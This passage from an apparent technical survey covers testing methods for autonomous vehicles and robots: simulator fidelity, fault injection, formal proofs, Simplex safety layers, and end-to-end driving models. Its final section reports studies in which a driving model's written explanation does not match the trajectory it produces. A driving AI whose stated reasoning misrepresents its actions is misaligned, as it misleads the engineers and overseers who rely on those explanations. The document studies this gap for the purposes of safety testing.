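The difference was largest in tests where another vehicle cut in front of the car. In runs of two and a half hours, a search in the simple simulator tried about 612 scenes on average and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search in the detailed simulator tried 320 scenes and found about 129 failures.

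The researchers then trained a model to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only for scenes where the model predicted agreement. In the same amount of time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone. It still missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of scenes that had passed in the simple simulator, this time using the detailed one, the car failed in 20% of the pedestrian scenes and the FrenetiX planner failed in 16% of its scenes.

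These results give less reason for optimism about simulation than the earlier bug studies did. A crude simulator can reproduce many of ArduPilot's bugs because they were logic errors, such as a command that started the wrong routine. But whether a car stops in time for a pedestrian depends much more on when its sensors detect the person and how the car brakes.

Even a detailed simulator differs from the real world. *DriveFuzz* reports 30 new bugs in two driving systems and three more in CARLA, the simulator used for the tests. A bug in the simulator can create a false failure or hide a real one. Adding detail also does not help with a hazard that nobody has included, such as the sharp rocks missing from JPL's Monte Carlo trials.

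Engineers can check a simulator by recreating past events. Timperley and colleagues recount that after the ExoMars lander crashed on Mars in October 2016, at a cost of about $350 million, investigators simulated the circumstances and the simulated lander crashed too. The simulation was realistic enough to reproduce the crash once the investigators knew which conditions to simulate.

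## Injecting faults between components

A simulator lets engineers vary the surroundings, but some failures also require the software to produce a particular wrong value, such as the low damage score that Waymo's software gave a pole its car then hit. A tester could wait a long time for the software to produce such a value by itself. In fault injection, the tester inserts the value and observes how the rest of the system responds.

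### The procedure

The tester first records a fault-free run of a scene, known as a golden run, and then makes four choices:

- **Interface:** the point between two components at which to make the change, such as the cost map that terrain evaluation passes to the planner.
- **Value:** what to write there.
- **Time:** when the wrong value appears.
- **Duration:** how long it stays.

The tester then repeats the run with the wrong value in place and compares the two runs. If the vehicle behaves as before, the tester needs to find out why. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, inject faults into OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, and first check whether the faulty code ran. If it did not, the fault was dormant, and the run does not show whether the system can cope with it. If the code ran and nothing visible changed, the system may have masked the error, or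 the error may not have mattered for that task.

When an injected fault changes the system's behaviour, the system may detect and report the error, or it may fail silently, as when a vehicle collides without raising an alarm. De Rosa and colleagues had to check the final state independently to find silent failures, because OpenStack could report that it had created something that was unusable.

### Lowering an obstacle's score

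The cost map is a convenient place to inject a fault because each cell holds a single number. Nav2, an open-source navigation system for mobile robots, lets a robot cross cells with values from 0 to 252 at increasing cost, but its planner treats 253 and 254 as obstacles, according to *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a simplified planner picks the path with the lowest total, where each cell adds 50 plus its own value. The straight path to the goal is 100 cells long, and a pallet covers 10 of them. A detour of 120 empty cells has a total of 120 × 50 = 6,000. If the tester overwrites the pallet's cells with a value v, the straight path's total is 5,000 + 10v.

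| Value written for the pallet | Cost of straight path | Cost of detour | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 (correct) | Not allowed | 6,000 | Goes round |
| 252 | 7,520 | 6,000 | Goes round |
| 101 | 6,010 | 6,000 | Goes round |
| 99 | 5,990 | 6,000 | Hits the pallet |

The planner stops avoiding the pallet once the value drops just below 100. The tester can find this critical value in eight runs by repeatedly halving the range, as long as lowering the value never makes the robot more cautious.

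The critical value depends on the scene. Here it is five times the number of extra cells in the detour, so it would be 10 for a detour of 102 cells and 250 for one of 150. With the longer detour, an error of five points, from 254 to 249, is enough to cause a collision. The tester therefore has to repeat the search for detours of different lengths.

The result of a test also depends on where the fault is injected. Nav2 builds its cost map from several layers and keeps the highest known value for each cell. If a pallet is in both the sensor layer and the stored map, setting the sensor layer's value to 0 changes nothing, because Nav2 still uses the value from the stored map. The tester has to overwrite a cell's value after Nav2 has merged the layers to learn how far the planner depends on it.

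A design fault would give the same low score every time, so the tester should also keep injecting the wrong value until the robot has passed the pallet. If the tester changes the value for only one update, the next update restores the correct value before the robot has moved far.

### Corrupting a list of vehicles

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much these choices matter. They altered the vehicle positions that a simulated car's perception system passed to its controller as the car crossed a junction where five other vehicles had right of way. Of their 18,356 runs, 8,695 had no injected fault, and about 1% of those ended in a collision.

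Deleting a vehicle from the data multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2. Delaying the data by 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding the third vehicle or adding a false one in its place cut the odds to about a quarter of the baseline. The researchers attribute this drop to the starting positions and speeds in their scenario, so a fault that looks harmless at this junction might be dangerous at another.

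They also report that every type of fault reduced the car's smallest distance to another vehicle, even when collisions did not clearly increase, and they interpret this as hidden risk. The figures do not support that interpretation well. In half of the injection runs, the software made one random draw at the start to determine whether to apply the fault, with a probability between 1% and 50%. About 18% of those runs would have contained a fault, but the average distance across all of them was 1.73 m below the baseline of 8.62 m. To produce that drop alone, the faulty runs would have had to bring the vehicles 9.5 m closer on average, which is more than the entire baseline distance, so something else must have differed between the two groups of runs.

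The collision results are more plausible, because the odds of a collision were no higher than the baseline when the probability of a fault was 1% or 5%, but 8.5 times as high when it was 50%. However, these results come from only one junction and a simplified controller.

### RIOT: tracing a bug back to an external input

An injected value may be one that a component never receives in service. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, address this problem with a method called RIOT, which begins with a failure in one component and works outwards. It has four steps:

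1. **Unit-level robustness testing.** The tester replays recorded messages to one component, replacing some values with awkward ones such as −1 or "not a number", until the component crashes or breaks a stated limit. This is much faster than running the whole robot.
2. **Generalization.** Software reduces the recording to the few messages that cause the failure, using the delta debugging method that Von Stein and Elbaum applied to simulated scenes. It then identifies which fields in those messages matter and varies them to learn a rule that describes the dangerous inputs.
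3. **Permeability analysis.** The tester varies the inputs to the whole system, such as sensor readings and commands, and checks statistically whether the fields in the rule change in response.
4. **Activation.** A search algorithm adjusts those external inputs to bring the internal fields closer to the dangerous range. If it succeeds, the result is a recording of external inputs that reproduces the failure.

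The idea of permeability comes from research on how errors propagate. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (Natella, Winter and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Hiller and co-authors, who estimated the probabilities that an error passes from the system's inputs to a component, through the component, and on to the system's outputs. If these probabilities were 50%, 20% and 10%, and independent, 1% of wrong inputs would affect the vehicle's behaviour. A tester who watched only the vehicle would need about 100 wrong inputs to see one effect, while a tester who fed errors directly to the component and watched its output would need about five.

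RIOT's third step tests only whether an external input affects the internal value. The fourth step searches for an input that produces a given value, because robots are too noisy and their timing varies too much for the tester to calculate one.

Katz and colleagues demonstrated RIOT on the software of the four-wheeled Husky robot. They altered a recording of a few thousand messages sent to the robot's path-planning component, which crashed. Delta debugging reduced the recording to a single message that updated part of the map. The crash depended on two fields in that message, x and y, and occurred when their product was negative or very large.

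Permeability analysis showed that the robot's velocity and goal both affected these fields. The activation search then showed that an ordinary command was enough to cause the crash. An operator only had to send the robot to a goal in a strip along the lower edge of the map, with x between −100 and 100 and y between −100 and −80.

The researchers estimate that random testing would need about 60,000 goals for a 90% chance of hitting this strip. That figure implies the tester draws goals from an area roughly 10,000 units across, nearly all of it off the map. If the map extends equally far in every direction from its centre, the strip covers a tenth of it, and 22 random goals on the map would give the same chance. RIOT's advantage in this example is therefore much smaller over a tester who tries only valid goals.

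The bug was also not reachable in Husky's standard software, which ignores partial map updates and uses complete maps. Katz and colleagues changed the code to use the updates so they could demonstrate the last two steps. The example shows that the method can connect an internal bug to an external input, but it did not uncover a danger to Husky's users.

A crash is easy to notice, but to look for silent failures, a tester would have to give RIOT a limit to check, for example that a planned path must not cross a detected obstacle. The unusual values that RIOT injects would also need to change, because a silent failure can come from an ordinary value, such as a low score for a rock.

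### DriveFI: predicting which injections are dangerous

Even at a well-chosen interface, there are too many combinations of value and time to test them all. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) calculated in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* that injecting 41 types of fault at each of 2,400 moments in one driving scenario would require 98,400 tests, which would take 615 days at nine minutes each. Their tool, DriveFI, predicted which injections would be dangerous and simulated only those.

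It made these predictions with a Bayesian network, a model in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables feeding into it. The links followed the flow of data through the driving system, from perceived objects to planned commands to throttle, brakes and steering, and from one moment to the next. The researchers trained the network on simulated drives with and without random faults. For each possible injection, DriveFI then:

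1. took the recorded values from a fault-free drive;
2. set one variable to the wrong value and removed the links from its usual causes, since the injection now determined it;
3. calculated the car's most likely speed, position and heading one step later;
4. recalculated the safety potential, the free distance minus the stopping distance, which AV-Fuzzer later used to guide its search;
5. selected the injection if the safety potential had been positive and was now zero or negative.

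In the researchers' example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle changes lane in front of it and cuts its safety potential from 20 m to 2 m. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², speeding up by less than 0.4 m/s uses up the remaining 2 m. Before the lane change, it would have had to speed up by 3.4 m/s to use up the original 20 m. A throttle error injected just after the lane change is therefore far more dangerous than one injected before it.

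For three urban scenarios with Baidu's Apollo 3.0, DriveFI selected 561 critical faults in less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours. Of these faults, 460 (82%) led to a hazard, defined as coming within 1 m of an obstacle or leaving the lane. Critical moments included when a pedestrian first entered the car's model of its surroundings and when the car began to brake. In one scenario, no vehicle was close enough for any single fault to be critical.

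Jha and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 3,690 times by comparing the four hours with the 615 days. Including the time to simulate the selected faults reduces this to about 250 times, although the 615 days covered only one of the three scenarios.

By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. New sensor data usually replaced wrong values before they could do harm, the software's filters smoothed out others, and many scenes had nothing nearby to hit. But many of these tests were of a different kind from DriveFI's, such as flipping single bits in the graphics processor of an NVIDIA driving system. A tester picking at random from DriveFI's own list would have found one of the 460 known hazards about once in 640 tests. That is a fairer comparison, and still far below DriveFI's rate of four in five.

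Most of the selected faults were extreme values that lasted for a single moment. A terrain evaluator that always scores a certain rock slightly too low has a different kind of fault, and DriveFI's one-step prediction would miss a danger that builds up slowly.

### Injection benchmarks from 2026

Some recent work still concentrates on hardware. *FaultGene* (2026) delays and misaligns sensor data and flips bits in the processors that run the driving software. Three other studies from 2026 inject higher-level faults into a car's mission commands, the skills a robot carries out, and the rules a navigation system receives.

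In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) corrupted the commands of a mission planner in a simple highway simulator. The faulty commands made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget, none of which necessarily involves a collision. Waymo's cars similarly entered closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. Monitors that checked only for driving dangers such as collisions detected none of the simulated faults, and the car completed 40% to 48% of its missions.

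A new monitor raised the success rate to 73% by predicting, before it allowed each command, whether the rest of the mission would still be possible. A monitor that checked only the mission's current state noticed a problem in 41% of runs, but success stayed at 44%, often because it was too late to recover. The new monitor checks for the same three kinds of trouble that the researchers injected, so the experiment does not show how it would handle a fault they had not thought of. They also left the car's perception intact.

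*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in which a language model chooses among skills such as navigating to an object or photographing it. Some injected faults made a skill falsely report success, such as telling the robot it had arrived when it was at the wrong viewpoint. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the paper's agent completed 62.9% of 161 tasks without faults and 56.7% with them. A simpler agent, ReAct, fell from the same 62.9% to 54.9%. With three attempts per task, the 1.8-percentage-point gap between the two agents under faults could easily be chance.

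The results combine false reports of success with faults that the skills reported correctly, so they do not measure how often an agent detected the false reports. The researchers injected this set of faults only in a text version of the tasks, with no cameras or physical motion. When they repeated successful text runs in a physical simulator, only 57.3% succeeded, even without injected faults. On a real four-legged robot, they injected timeouts and low battery readings, which the robot's built-in checks caught, but they did not inject false reports of success.

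Chae and colleagues tested an interface that turns an operator's typed instructions into rules for Nav2, such as keeping out of a zone for half an hour. A language model writes the rules in a fixed format, and a conventional program checks them before they can change the cost map. The researchers injected 37 faults, including broken files, values out of range and rules that contradicted each other. The checking program rejected all 37, and the robot kept its previous mission each time.

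All of these faults broke a written rule, but the language models' own mistakes often did not. When four models translated 150 instructions, the program accepted between 3 and 20 wrong translations from each, 40 in total. Six of the 40 left out a forbidden zone or an instruction to keep away from people. The best model once omitted the order to stay out of one zone but translated everything else correctly, so the result looked valid. The researchers used only correct rules in their driving experiments and did not test what a robot would do with a wrong one.

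### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

The main objection to fault injection, illustrated by the Nav2 results, is that testers tend to inject errors that are easy to generate. A system may handle those errors well and still be vulnerable to the mistakes its developers actually make.

To examine how large the difference is, Natella and colleagues inserted more than 10,000 typical programming mistakes into components of ten C and C++ programs and recorded the components' output. When a mistake corrupted the output, it often corrupted a large amount of data, and the wrong values were usually close to the right ones. The component often gave no error signal. Flipped bits, a traditional choice for injection, were rare. The programs were ordinary ones, and the mistakes were artificial, though based on common bugs. Still, the findings suggest that a tester should inject small, silent errors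 as well as extreme values.

Another response is to base the injected faults on past bugs. *IBIR* (2020) uses bug reports to decide what to inject and where. The resulting faults indicated a test suite's quality better than standard code changes did. De Rosa and colleagues trained two language models on 5,007 real bugs and compared them with hand-written rules. On 20 functions that all three methods altered, the rules caused seven silent failures, while one model caused two and the other four. The models' faults more often crashed the service immediately. A tester looking for silent failures would therefore have done better with the rules than with the models trained on real bugs.

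The objection has less force when the tester injects at an interface. A planner that receives a low score for a rock responds in the same way whether the cause is a flipped bit, a coding mistake or a design that ignores sharpness. The tester therefore only has to inject a value that a real fault could produce, without reproducing the fault itself. RIOT's last two steps try to determine whether the component would ever produce that value.

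### Tolerating a fault and finding one

Passing an injection test shows that a system tolerates a particular error, not that it is free of faults. A collision in such a test does not prove that a fault exists, either. If engineers had overwritten a pole's damage score with a low one and Waymo's car had hit the pole, they would have learned that the car depended on the score, but not that the software itself gave some poles scores that were too low.

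Passing a fault-injection test can be misleading. If an engineer had added 3 km to the HAKUTO-R lander's altitude readings to imitate a broken rangefinder, the software would have rejected them, as intended. The lander crashed because its software also rejected correct readings when the altitude did change by 3 km.

An injection can expose an existing fault if the fault lies in how the software reacts to the injected value. Making Waymo's software predict that a loading school bus was about to leave could have exposed the flaw in its priorities before the August 2025 update activated it. Similarly, forcing Uber's software to change an object's classification could have revealed that it lost the object's tracking history when the classification changed.

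To find faults in the component that produces the score, engineers can use the critical value from an injection test to decide which scores to look for in recorded drives. In the pallet example, they would look for any solid obstacle that the unmodified software scored below 100.

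## Proving that a vehicle will avoid obstacles

A fault-injection test shows how a vehicle responds to one wrong value in one scene. A formal proof can cover every scene, including those nobody thought of, but only in a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. If the real vehicle differs from the model, it can have a fault despite the proof.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains how a proof covers more cases than a test. A test runs one version of the software with particular settings, such as a top speed of 2 m/s. A proof uses symbols in place of numbers, so it holds for every speed and setting. In the paper's model, an obstacle may move in any direction at any speed up to a limit, and the proof must hold for all of these movements.

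The requirement has to be exact, and "no collisions" is too strict, because somebody can walk into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues prove four versions:

- **Static safety:** the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- **Passive safety:** the robot never touches any obstacle while it is moving. If something runs into it, the robot has already stopped.
- **Passive friendly safety:** the robot also stops far enough away for a moving obstacle to brake.
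- **Passive orientation safety:** the robot is responsible only for obstacles within its field of view, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it can see.

### The required distance

The model follows the dynamic window algorithm, a common method that rules out any path on which the robot could not stop in time. At each decision, the controller can brake fully, keep the robot still if it has already stopped, or accelerate along a new curve. It may accelerate only if the robot is far enough from every obstacle.

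For passive safety, that distance depends on five quantities: the robot's speed v, its maximum acceleration A, its braking b, the longest time ε between two decisions, and the obstacles' maximum speed V. In the worst case, the robot starts to accelerate just as an obstacle heads straight for it:

- Until the next decision, the robot speeds up from v to v + Aε and travels vε + ½Aε².
- It then brakes to a stop, which takes another (v + Aε)² ÷ 2b.
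- The robot has now been moving for ε + (v + Aε) ÷ b seconds, and the obstacle has come closer by V times that.

Adding these up and rearranging gives the condition in the paper:

distance > v²/2b + V × v/b + (A/b + 1) × (½Aε² + ε(v + V)).

A robot moving at 1 m/s among people who walk at up to 1 m/s needs 1.70 m of clearance to be sure of stopping before it meets a person, if it can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds. It travels 0.05 m before it can react and 0.55 m while braking, and a person can approach by 1.10 m in the total time.

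The paper's table of passive-safety distances gives 0.61 m for this robot, which assumes stationary obstacles. The theorem is unaffected, and the paper's table of maximum speeds includes the obstacle's movement. But an engineer who copied 0.61 m into a controller would create a latent fault that caused harm only when somebody walked towards the robot. Uber's software had a similar fault in Tempe because it treated unidentified objects as stationary, which amounts to setting V to zero.

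The derivation above covers only motion in a straight line, so the proof uses induction to cover curves as well. Its central claim is that whenever the robot is moving, its distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/2b + V × v/b, which is enough room to stop. This is true at the start because the robot is stationary. Mitsch and colleagues then show that none of the three options, followed by up to ε seconds of motion, can make the claim false, so it stays true after any number of decisions. They used KeYmaera, a program that checks such proofs. It completed 85% of the steps automatically, but the researchers had to supply the central claim.

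### Faults that survive the proof

Mitsch and colleagues extend the theorem to robots with imperfect sensing and braking. If the robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong by up to a known amount, the controller adds that amount to the required distance. Weak brakes and errors in measured speed need similar corrections. Each correction works only if the real error stays within the limit the engineers chose.

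The next table shows what happens to the robot in the example when one assumption is wrong and the controller does not know it.

| What differs from the model | Distance the robot needs | Distance the controller enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70 m | 1.70 m |
| The position estimate is up to 0.5 m off | 2.20 m | 1.70 m |
| A wet floor halves the braking | 3.30 m | 1.70 m |
| The controller stalls for half a second | 3.75 m | 1.70 m |
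| Somebody runs at 3 m/s | 3.90 m | 1.70 m |
| The tracker has dropped the obstacle | 1.70 m | None |

Most of these errors would go unnoticed in ordinary driving, because people rarely head straight for a robot at full speed.

The last row matters most for a vehicle that senses a hazard and still drives into it. In the model, the controller checks its distance to every obstacle, but in a real vehicle it can check only those that tracking and classification pass on. If one of those stages discards a person, the controller correctly checks everything else and accelerates. The theorem is still true of the model, but the vehicle no longer meets its assumptions.

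Like MoDitector's planning check, the formula does not account for damage scores, so a car that enforced it for every detected object would stop for a plastic bag as well as a utility pole. Developers therefore want to filter out harmless objects first, but the proof would not cover errors in the filter. It also does not cover hazards that nobody lists as obstacles, such as deep water or the sharp rocks that damaged Curiosity's wheels.

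The program on the robot may also differ from the proved algorithm, for example because a programmer typed a minus sign instead of a plus. Mitsch and colleagues mention an earlier project that addressed this problem. It proved that a C program correctly implemented the dynamic window algorithm, but it relied on an informal argument for how the robot moves. The two kinds of proof together make a stronger case than either alone.

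### Monitors derived from the proof

A method called ModelPlex turns the assumptions of such a proof into checks that run on the robot. It compares each measured value with the previous one and tests whether the model allows the change. Running the model would be too slow, so KeYmaera X, a newer version of the prover, derives simple arithmetic conditions from it in advance and proves them correct.

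For the passive-safety model, these conditions include that no obstacle moves faster than V, that at most ε seconds pass between decisions, and that the controller accelerates only when the distance formula permits it. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a safe response such as stopping.

The monitor's protection depends on which condition failed. If the controller wrongly commands acceleration, the monitor can block the command before it reaches the motors, and braking is still safe because the robot has kept enough distance until then. If somebody runs at 3 m/s, the robot may already be too close when the monitor detects it. Braking at once is still sensible, but the proof no longer guarantees that the robot will stop in time.

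A monitor of this kind can detect obstacles that the controller's tracker has discarded only if it gets obstacle positions from another source.

In a simulator, testers could give the monitor the true positions while the robot uses its own estimates. This would also help with the oracle problem, since the proof supplies the rule for judging each decision. Suppose the robot in the example accelerates when a person is 1.5 m away, and the person then turns aside. A collision check would pass the run, but the monitor would fail it because the robot needed 1.70 m. The monitor can therefore reveal an error even when, by luck, no collision follows.

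### Checking a collision-avoidance table for aircraft

Formal analysis can also find faults in a component that was not designed to be formally proved safe. ACAS X, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its advice comes mainly from a table of scores that engineers computed by optimization, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table is therefore an intermediate component that can give bad advice even when it receives the correct positions of both aircraft.

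Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, could not verify the table directly, because one of its two parts alone has 38,053,125 points. They worked in three steps instead:

1. For each piece of advice, they derived a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which following that advice prevents a near-collision. A near-collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.
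2. They proved in KeYmaera that the safe regions are correct.
3. They compared the advice stored in the table with the safe regions, point by point.

The comparison looks for counterexamples, which are points where the table's advice is unsafe. In a simplified case, two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 knots, and the table's advice to one pilot is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In the model, the pilot has 5 seconds to react and then accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more. At that minimum acceleration, the aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach the required climb rate and another 2.4 to get 100 feet above its original height. Over the full 10.5 seconds, the two aircraft close by about 2.9 nautical miles. The advice is therefore safe only if they start at least 3 miles apart, including the 500-foot margin. If the table gives this advice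 at 2 miles, that point is a counterexample.

The comparison found parts of the table that were provably safe and also counterexamples, which Jeannin and colleagues reported to the ACAS X developers. A counterexample does not always mean that aircraft would collide, because the 2015 analysis rejected any advice that was not safe to follow indefinitely, and ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. A longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), therefore also accepts advice that a later instruction can correct. Some of the table's advice still conflicted with the theorem.

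The proof assumes that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known perfectly and that the intruder flies in a straight line. The software interpolates between the points of the table and adjusts some scores in flight, for example near the ground, but the comparison of stored points does not cover those adjustments.

Jeannin and colleagues suggest using the same approach for other systems built by optimization or machine learning. For a learned driving planner, engineers could prove which manoeuvres are safe in a simple model of traffic, then search the planner's choices for any that fall outside that set. But a planner that works from camera images has no table of points to go through, so engineers could check only a sample of its choices.

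### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

Model checking, a different kind of formal analysis, uses a program to explore every state that a simplified version of the software can reach. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how model checking found a fault of the same kind as one that later stopped a program running in space.

Remote Agent was an experimental NASA program that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities without instructions from Earth. In 1997, two years before its flight, researchers used a model checker called SPIN to check part of the component that issues commands. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. SPIN found five errors, one of them only an inefficiency. The developers said testing would probably have missed them.

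One error involved a task that checks for new events and goes to sleep if there are none:

1. The task looks at a counter of events and sees no change.
2. Before it falls asleep, another task signals an event.
3. The first task goes to sleep anyway and misses the event.

The remedy is to prevent any interruption between the check and the sleep.

Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe on 17 May 1999. The next morning it failed to shut down the ion engine. According to SpaceDaily, the spacecraft was healthy and the software appeared active, but the component that issues commands had stopped. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was the same mistake as in 1997, in code that programmers had written after the first analysis and that nobody had model-checked.

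More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the bug. A team member told journalist McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. Even if those runs had matched flight conditions, they would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the bug caused a failure in at most 1 run in 1,000. They did not match, because the bug depended on exact timing, which was different in flight.

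The researchers then tested whether their methods could have found the bug in advance. They got the source code and knew that the error involved communication between two parts of the program, but not where it was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and another modelled them and found the deadlock within a weekend. Some of the researchers had recognized the pattern from 1997, so the result does not show how fast a team without that experience would have been.

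Model checking suits this kind of fault because a few tasks can interleave in only a finite number of ways, and a deadlock is wrong whatever the surroundings. A low score for a dangerous rock is harder to find this way, because the checker would need a definition of a dangerous rock. Simplifying the code into a model can also remove errors. Havelund and colleagues did not prove that their model preserved every error in the code, although every error they found in the model was also in the code.

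### A simple layer that can override a complex one

Modern driving software relies on neural networks that are too large for current methods to verify. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced, adds a second, much simpler controller that engineers can verify. The complex controller drives until the vehicle approaches an unsafe state, and then the simple one takes over.

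*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier version for obstacle detection. Its safety layer looks for obstacles in lidar data with a geometric method instead of a neural network. The method is certain to detect an object at distance x if the object's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, it is certain to detect an object 50 cm high from up to 30 m away. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from a speed of at most about 19 m/s, which is therefore its highest safe speed for objects of that height. For an object 25 cm high, detection is certain only within 5 m, and the highest safe speed drops to under 8 m/s.

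The safety layer does not classify the objects it detects, so it cannot assign them a wrong damage score, but it may brake for objects beside the road. Synergistic Simplex therefore lets the layer use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

The researchers compared the designs in a driving simulator. They recorded a learned driving system's commands on an empty road and replayed them after adding a stationary obstacle, so the car drove as if the obstacle were not there. They ran each design 10 times per scene.

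| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle close to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Hit it in all 10 runs | Finished 10 of 10 routes |
| With Perception Simplex | Stopped in all 10 runs | Finished 1 of 10 |
| With Synergistic Simplex | Stopped in all 10 runs | Finished 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle beside the lane. In a separate experiment with a different planner, the safety layer reported the obstacle's position to the planner instead of only stopping the car, and the planner got around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

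The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away, so it would not have applied to Elaine Herzberg, who was walking across the car's path. It also requires working sensors and, in the new version, correct lane boundaries. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with wrong lane boundaries is dangerous anyway. They acknowledge that the new design is riskier than the old one if the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, but call the increase marginal. Their own formula does not show that it is. The probability of a failure in that case is

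f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃,

where f₁ is the chance that the lane error causes a failure directly, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. If f₁ is 0.2 and f₂ is 0.9, the result is 0.24 when f₃ is 0.05 but 0.56 when f₃ is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the older design. The paper does not measure f₃. In its experiments, the lane boundaries and the list of obstacles also come from the same learned model, which could make simultaneous errors more likely.

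This design might not help with hazards that a car detects but underrates. As Bansal and colleagues describe it, the safety layer intervenes when the learned system has missed a critical obstacle, but Waymo's car had detected the pole. To prevent that crash, the safety layer would have to intervene whenever the car is about to hit something, even if the learned system has already detected it.

### What AI-written proofs cover

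Proving a complete program correct used to take a huge amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines of driving software would take about 2,300 person-years.

AI is making such proofs easier to write. According to the same article, language models could already write proofs under an expert's guidance in late 2025, and the process could be fully automated within years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models because a small, trustworthy program checks every proof and rejects invalid ones, so a model's mistakes do no harm.

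The usefulness of such a proof to a vehicle depends on the property it covers. A proof that a program has no memory errors would be useful, since these errors can corrupt a cost map or stop a planner, but the program could still give a dangerous rock a score of 0.1.

Making proofs easier to produce could help most where engineers already have a precise requirement. An AI could prove that a robot's code enforces the distance formula, which would extend Mitsch and colleagues' verification of the algorithm to the program itself. But the proof would not show that the requirement is the right one. A proof that GESTALT met its specification would not have protected Curiosity's wheels, because the specification left out the sharpness of rocks.

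## Driving models that describe a hazard and do not act on it

Fault injection and formal proofs both rely on values that engineers can name, such as the distance to an obstacle or the damage score of a pole. Newer driving systems have fewer of these values. An end-to-end model uses one neural network, or several trained together, to turn camera images into a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an end-to-end model built around a language model. Many also write a short explanation of what they are about to do.

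Engineers can read the model's explanation, but it is not a reliable replacement for the missing values, because a model can write that it will stop for a pedestrian and then output a trajectory that does not stop.

### From camera images to a trajectory

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a VLA model that works in three steps:

1. An encoder converts images from the car's cameras into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
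2. The language model reads these tokens and the car's recent movement, and writes an explanation that links a cause to a decision, such as stopping because a light is red.
3. A trajectory decoder starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in ten steps into a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.

The decoder receives both the explanation and the language model's internal record of the images and the car's movement, so it can produce a good trajectory without using the explanation.

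NVIDIA has tested the model in a car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan. The company says the industry is increasingly adopting end-to-end designs. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes the same trend, but notes that some new designs merge only parts of the old pipeline into larger components.

### What joint training removes and what it hides

NVIDIA argues for end-to-end models on the grounds that they have no hand-built interfaces between perception, prediction and planning, so training can improve the whole system at once. The Tempe crash partly supports this argument. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history when her classification changed, which a network with no separate classification stage cannot do.

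But if a jointly trained model does not produce damage scores, engineers cannot search recorded drives for poles with low scores or overwrite a score to see how the planner responds. Yu and colleagues argue that such networks are harder to verify because their internal values do not correspond to the terms used in driving requirements, such as lanes, pedestrians and right of way. Joint training also does not help if a hazard is treated as harmless in the training data, as sharp rocks were in Curiosity's early drives.

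A driving model has the equivalent of a latent fault when a hazard appears in its explanation or internal activity but its trajectory does not depend on that hazard. Suppose a model has learned to slow down at every crosswalk, whether or not anyone is there. It will pass every test with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and its explanations will correctly mention the pedestrian. The fault will cause a failure only when someone crosses elsewhere.

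### How often the explanation and the trajectory disagree

Yu and colleagues examined 150 explanations and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first judged each explanation without looking at the trajectory. A third were unreliable, usually because they described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. They then checked whether the trajectory carried out the manoeuvre described in each of the 100 reliable explanations.

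| Trajectory | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the explanation | 72 | 2 |
| Does not match | 19 | 7 |

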